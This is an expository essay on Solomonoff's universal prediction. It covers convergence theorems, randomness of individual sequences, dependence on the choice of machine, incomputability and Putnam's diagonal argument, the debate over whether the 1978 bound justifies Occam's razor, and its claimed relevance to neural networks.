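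A finite total squared error doesn't guarantee that the ratio of the forecast to the true probability converges to 1. Suppose the bits are independent, the nth bit is 1 with probability 1/n, and a predictor forecasts 2/n instead, from the second bit on. The squared gaps are 1/n², so their total is finite. But the sum of 1/n is infinite, so with probability 1 the 1s never stop appearing, and each time one appears, the forecast is twice the true probability. M can't make this error, because its total KL divergence is finite, whereas the divergence here would be about 0.3/n at each step, which has an infinite sum. A proof that the ratio converges therefore has to use information in the divergence that is lost in the squared error.

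Peter Gács was the first to prove that M/μ, the ratio of the two forecasts, converges. In a 2003 paper, Hutter strengthened this result by showing that the expected sum of (√(M/μ) − 1)² along the bits that actually occur is at most ln(1/w).

The restriction to bits that actually occur is necessary, and Hutter criticizes Vitányi and Li for omitting it from their theorem. Hutter and Muchnik give an example in which the probability of a 1 at step n is 1/(2n³), so the sequence of all zeros has probability 0.45. On that sequence, the probability M assigns to a 1 is at least a constant times 1/n², so its ratio to the true probability grows at least in proportion to n. For the zeros, which do occur, the ratio tends to 1, and the difference between the two probabilities tends to 0 for both symbols.

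### Individual random sequences

Convergence with μ-probability 1 does not guarantee convergence on any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses, since each has probability zero. In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined randomness for individual sequences. In an equivalent form due to Levin, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c·μ(x) for every initial string x of the sequence, so no computable regularity lets M outperform μ by more than a fixed factor. Such sequences pass every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers, and together they have μ-probability 1. One might expect M's forecasts to converge on all of them, and Vitányi and Li state that the ratio converges on exactly the random sequences.

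Hutter and Muchnik disproved this. They first build a random sequence α for the fair coin, one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. M can't give both continuations more than 2⁻ⁿ, because the string they extend has a probability of at most twice that. So M(x) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for the first n bits x of α, for every n, which makes α random with c = 1.

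Next they take the fair coin's measure and keep only the sequences that come before α in dictionary order. The result is a semimeasure, ν, that a program can approach from below, because better approximations to M only move α later in the order. If the next bit of α is 0, every sequence that matches α up to that bit but has a 1 there comes after α, so ν gives the 0 probability 1.

Finally, they mix eight parts of ν with one part of M. The mixture still dominates every semimeasure that M does, so it is universal too. But wherever α continues with 01, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, while the true probability is 1/2. Since α is random, this happens at a fixed fraction of steps, so the error does not converge to zero. The 1978 theorem still holds for the mixture, because α has probability zero.

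The counterexample applies to some universal semimeasures, and Hutter and Muchnik left open whether it applies to all of them. Tor Lattimore and Hutter later extended the result to a wide class. The converse fails for every universal semimeasure, because some computable source always has a nonrandom sequence on which the ratio converges to 1.

Other predictors do converge on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik constructed one by mixing only measures and semimeasures that are very nearly measures. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, doesn't mix at all. After each string x, his predictor selects the computable measure Q with the smallest value of

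$$3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)$$

and uses Q's forecast for the next bit. One K(Q) together with −log₂ Q(x) is the length of a description that first specifies Q and then uses it to encode x. The other two favor simple measures.

On a random sequence, μ scores within a constant of the best possible value, so only finitely many measures are simple enough to match or beat its score. If the sequence is not random for one of these measures, the gap between its score and μ's grows without limit, and the measure is eventually ruled out. For the remaining measures, Milovanov uses Vladimir Vovk's 1987 theorem that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, their forecasts along it converge to each other.

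The expected total squared error of this predictor is also finite, but the proven bound is on the order of K(μ)·2^(1.5·K(μ)). For a 100-bit source, that is about 10⁴⁷, compared with 34.7 for M′. The exponential factor comes from counting every measure the predictor might select at some point. Milovanov knows of no sequence on which it selects anywhere near that many, and hopes a much smaller bound can be proved.

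## Judging claims that rest on the theorem

The 1978 bound holds when the source is computable, the universal machine is chosen in advance, and the predictor is M′ or M itself. Anyone who applies the bound to the weather, a market or a neural network has to show that these conditions hold, or work out how much of the bound still holds without them. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem may not support the conclusion drawn from it, and the dispute over Occam's razor is about one such conclusion.

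### Is the source computable?

If no program can calculate the source's probabilities, K(μ) is undefined, but part of the bound survives. M′ dominates every computable measure. Let ρ be any of them, with dominance constant w_ρ. Then for every string x that μ can produce,

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M'(x)}=\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\rho(x)}+\ln\frac{\rho(x)}{M'(x)}\ \le\ \ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\rho(x)}+\ln\frac1{w_\rho}$$

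Averaging over the n-bit strings turns the first term on the right into Dₙ(μ‖ρ), the KL divergence between the source and its computable approximation. The rest of the proof never uses the computability of μ, so

$$\text{total squared error over }n\text{ bits}\ \le\ \tfrac12\big[D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)+K(\rho)\ln 2\big]$$

again leaving out the machine's constant c. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the same inequality for the divergence. Since M′ doesn't depend on ρ, we can use whichever ρ gives the smallest bound, and a different one for each n.

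Even if no program can calculate a coin's bias, Laplace's rule for predicting the tosses is computable. Its dominance constant of 1/(n + 1) limits Dₙ to ln(n + 1), so over a million tosses the divergence adds at most 6.9 to the bound. If Laplace's rule takes 50 bits to program, the whole bound is about 24, or 0.000024 per toss. The whole bound grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Hutter gives a sharper estimate for mixtures of this type, in which the divergence grows as (d/2)·ln n for a source with d unknown parameters. The coin has one unknown parameter, so its divergence grows half as fast as the ln(n + 1) limit.

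A cruder approximation can leave a permanent error. Suppose the approximation ρ has a 100-bit description and diverges from the source by 0.001 nats per bit. The average squared error over n bits is then at most 0.0005 + 34.7/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows.

For some sources, no approximation helps. Suppose each bit of a sequence is one to which M′ gave a probability of ½ or less. The squared error of M′ is then at least ¼ at every step, so it totals at least n/4 over n bits. The bound is at least about 0.35n whatever ρ we choose, because the log loss of M′ is at least ln 2 per bit. No program can generate this sequence, since the total error on a computable sequence is finite.

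Hutter thinks we can safely ignore incomputable sources, because an incomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. In its usual form, that thesis is about what an algorithm can calculate, but Hutter's argument depends on a physical version, in which nature itself is computable. Sterkenburg considers the physical version hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that computability restricts statisticians but not, as far as he knew, nature.

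We can avoid the question by comparing M′ with other predictors instead of with the truth. Whatever produced a string, the log loss of M′ on it exceeds that of any computable predictor ρ by at most ln(1/w_ρ). Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, finds computability much more natural as a limit on the methods we can design than as a limit on the world. The comparison gives a weaker guarantee, though, because M′ may do badly on a sequence if every computable predictor does.

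### Which machine?

We can choose two universal machines whose values of K(μ) differ by as much as we like. A poor choice of machine can make the predictions less accurate as well as loosen the bound on their error.

On an ordinary universal machine where a 20-bit program prints 1s forever, the bound for that source is about 6.9. A second machine can be built that imitates the first only if its input begins with 1,000 zeros. If a 1 appears among the first 1,000 bits of input, the second machine copies everything after that 1 to the output. It is still universal, but almost all of its coin-flip inputs produce more coin flips. On the sequence of all 1s, its M therefore gives the next 1 a probability close to ½ for about the first 1,000 bits, which alone makes the total squared error about 250. Replacing 1,000 with a million makes it about 250,000.

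Hutter accepts that forecasts for short sequences can be arbitrary in this way. He suggests putting background knowledge y in front of the data, or giving it to the machine as an extra input, which replaces K(μ) with K(μ | y). A few thousand bits of highly regular background data would overcome the bias of the second machine. But for any fixed amount of background data, someone could build a machine with a stronger bias, so his suggestion works only for machines we already consider reasonable.

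Solomonoff came to see the choice of machine as useful. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he recalls that he long thought the dependence on it "was a serious flaw in the concept" and looked for an objective machine. By 2003 he was recommending that researchers build what they already know into the machine by giving short codes to concepts they expect to need. This shortens the source's description and so lowers the bound. Markus Müller, who tried to define algorithmic probability independently of the machine, concluded in 2010 that there was no way to remove the dependence completely.

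Solomonoff's answer is good if the machine is fixed before the data arrive. But someone who has already seen the data can design a machine that imitates a matching source after reading a single bit. The bound for that source is then ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, but it doesn't measure how well the source was predicted in advance. Prior knowledge also can't make the bound small for every candidate, because a small bound requires a large weight and the weights add up to at most 1. No more than 1,024 candidates can have weights of 1/1,024 or above.

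The same reasoning applies to Solomonoff's example of a switch from algebra to linguistics. If algebra takes 1,000 bits and linguistics another 5,000, the one-symbol bound for the combined source is about 2,079, compared with 347 for algebra alone. Small errors in algebra therefore don't show that errors in linguistics will be small. Building linguistic concepts into the machine would reduce the extra 5,000 bits, but building in more algebra might not.

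### M itself or an approximation?

No computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

For any computable predictor p, a program can generate a sequence on which p's total squared error is infinite. The program calculates p's forecast for the first bit and prints whichever bit p gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. It then gives p that bit, calculates the next forecast, and again prints the less likely bit, continuing forever. The resulting sequence is computable because a program produces it, but p never gives the correct bit a probability above ½, so its squared error is at least ¼ at every step. If the program can only approximate p's forecasts, it can work to within 0.01 and choose a bit with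 a probability of at most 0.51, and the total error is still infinite.

Against Laplace's rule, this program prints 010101…. The first forecast is a tie, so the program prints 0. Laplace's rule then puts the probability of a 1 at 1/3, so the program prints 1. That restores the tie, and the pattern repeats. M soon predicts the alternation, but Laplace's rule never does.

For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence that p fails to predict, using the program for p and a few fixed instructions. Every computable predictor therefore fails on a sequence only slightly more complex than itself. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a simple computable predictor could at least be universal over large sets of simple sequences. Putnam's argument implies that a predictor that converges on every sequence with a description of up to a million bits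 must itself have a description of nearly a million bits.

This doesn't apply to M, because no program can calculate M's forecasts. Sterkenburg uses a similar construction to prove that no program can even approach them from below. If one could, we could run it on longer and longer strings of 1s until its rising estimate showed that M forecasts another 1 with probability above ½. This would have to happen eventually, since M converges on the sequence of all 1s. We would then put a 0 there instead, add 1s until the estimate passed ½ again, add another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give each of those 0s a probability below ½, so it wouldn't converge, which contradicts the theorem. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on M's forecast, but it can't calculate how far they still are from it.

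The abstract of Solomonoff's 2009 chapter, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, says that the incomputability of universal prediction "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". His method is to search for candidates that are simple and have predicted the data well, then average their forecasts. We can't know whether we have found the best candidate, so he recommends finding candidates with as much total weight as possible in the time available.

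Such an approximation keeps part of the guarantee. If it is a computable mixture, it dominates every source it includes, and its total squared error on each is at most ½ ln(1/w), where w is the source's weight in the mixture. It loses the guarantee for the computable sources it leaves out. Adding more candidates as data arrive doesn't restore universality if a program decides when to add them, because the whole procedure is then a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it.

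Sterkenburg doubts that approximating M is a useful goal. He points out that for any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and a limit on computing steps so that the only program that runs within the limit is one for that predictor. Every computable method therefore approximates some version of M, so advice to approximate M amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. The choice among approximations depends on which sources we expect, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

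Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff's method conflict. Defenders answer the problem of machine dependence by pointing out that predictors built on different machines converge as the data grow, and they answer the problem of incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge.

Putnam's argument gives an example of two computable predictors that disagree forever on a computable sequence. Let p be a computable approximation that is a measure, and let α be the sequence constructed so that p never gives the next bit a probability above ½. The second predictor mixes p with the source that always produces α, giving each a weight of ½. Its total log loss on α is at most ln 2, so the probability it gives the correct bit converges to 1, while the probability p gives that bit stays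 at or below ½.

If both approximations had included α, they would have converged. The dilemma therefore doesn't undermine the use of an approximation on sources the approximation covers. But if the predictor in use is computable, the dilemma undermines the argument that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Even if M is the ideal and the approximation is only a means of calculating it, people act on the approximation's forecasts, and two people with the same ideal may never agree.

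### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The disputed claim is that following it makes us more likely to find the truth. In 1964 Solomonoff took the razor to mean that the hypothesis with the shortest description is the most likely, and cited it as a reason to think that his model might be valid. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi go further in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. As Sterkenburg quotes them, they write that the link between compression and good prediction had apparently never been rigorously proved, and that for predictors in Solomonoff's style "compression is almost always the best strategy". The argument is that M gives higher probability to continuations that make the data more compressible, and M's forecasts converge to the truth for every computable source, so a preference for simplicity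 leads to the truth.

Hutter adds an argument about the weights. Let w′ be any other way of assigning weights to the candidates, and suppose that a program can approach its values from below. Then

$$K(\mu)\ \le\ \log_2\frac{1}{w'(\mu)}+K(w')+\text{a constant}$$

so if w′ has a short program, switching to it can't improve the bound for any source by more than a small constant. Hutter also writes that, by a counting argument, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable for most sources.

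His example of black ravens shows how the weights can help. Suppose we treat every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, we would give the next 1,000 only about a 50% chance of all being black. The probability that every future raven is black would stay at zero however many black ravens we saw, because a uniform density gives zero probability to any exact proportion. If we instead put half the initial weight on the hypothesis that all ravens are black, its probability after 1,000 black ravens is 1,001/1,002. Complexity weights give a positive probability to this hypothesis and to every other computable proportion, with more for those that are simple to describe.

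Sterkenburg replies that the positive weight matters, not the preference for simplicity. If the hypothesis that all ravens are black started with a weight of only 0.001, its probability would still pass ½ after about 1,000 black ravens and reach 99.9% after a million. The bound of ln(1/w) on the total divergence holds for any mixture, whatever its weights. A mixture could give 99% of its weight to a very complicated source and 1% to "always 1". If "always 1" were true, the one-symbol bound would be ½ ln 100, about 2.3, and the forecasts would converge despite the preference for complexity.

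His 2016 paper restates the razor argument using a theorem of Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter. They proved that the versions of M for all universal machines are exactly the mixtures of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with positive, lower semicomputable weights. The restated argument is that a predictor that assumes a lower semicomputable source is reliable when the source is lower semicomputable. This is true, but it follows from the fact that a mixture learns any source it includes, and it gives no separate support to simplicity.

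Even the link between M and short programs depends on how we define M. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proves that we could replace the fair coin flips with the output of any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Apart from a technical condition on the machines, we would get the same class of predictors. A longer program can then count for more than a shorter one. With a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.7, for example, the input 000 has probability 0.343, while the shorter input 1 has probability 0.3.

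The same paper calls Hutter's claim that complexity weights are optimal "meaningless". The mixture with complexity weights is lower semicomputable, so it is itself one of the candidates. Suppose some other weighting gives it the weight v. If we take v away from it and divide v among all the candidates in proportion to 2^(−K), the forecasts stay the same, and every candidate now has a weight of at least v·2^(−K). Complexity weights are therefore optimal up to a constant, but so are the weights in every other mixture of this kind.

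A defender of the razor can still point out that no weighting could favor complexity throughout an infinite list. The weights add up to at most 1, and by Hutter's inequality, any weighting a program can approach from below must give very complex sources very small weights. Sterkenburg answers that this is simplicity only in a weak sense, because any set of weights defines its own description lengths, log₂(1/w) for a source with weight w. Calling the sources with large weights simple doesn't explain why the true source should be among them.

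Complexity determines the size of the bound for each source. Suppose the true source is number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on the list, and candidate i has weight 1/(i(i + 1)). Calculating the bound directly from this weight gives 693. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can be described in roughly 20 bits plus a constant, so Sterkenburg's redistribution reduces the bound to about 7 plus a constant that depends on v and the machine. The choice of weights matters more directly in a finite mixture that doesn't contain a universal one. With 1,024 equally weighted candidates, the bound is 3.5 for each. Raising one candidate's weight to ½ lowers its bound to 0.35 and raises the others' bounds to 3.8. This is worthwhile if the favored candidate is likely to be true, but the theorem doesn't give the probability that it is.

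### Neural networks and the 1978 bound

Several recent papers invoke Solomonoff induction to explain why deep neural networks predict well on data they were not trained on. Sterkenburg discusses one of them, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), in which Mingard and colleagues study networks that compute Boolean functions, rules that assign 0 or 1 to each string of input bits. They found that, with randomly chosen network parameters, the probability of each function roughly followed 2^(−C), where C is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and suggest exploring its optimality results. Sterkenburg finds the bias interesting but doubts that it helps to treat it as a proxy for a universal preference for simplicity. The bound ½·K(μ)·ln 2 does not transfer, because a trained network is computable and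 so fails on some computable sequences. Lempel–Ziv complexity can also be far larger than K. For example, a short program generates the binary digits of π, but the Lempel–Ziv algorithm detects no pattern in them. The more general bound would apply if the network's forecasts matched those of a mixture weighted by its own initial probabilities. The network would then make at most 50 wrong guesses on a noiseless function with initial probability 2⁻⁵⁰, if it always guessed the likelier label before seeing the answer. The 1978 theorem doesn't address whether training produces such forecasts, which depends on the training method.
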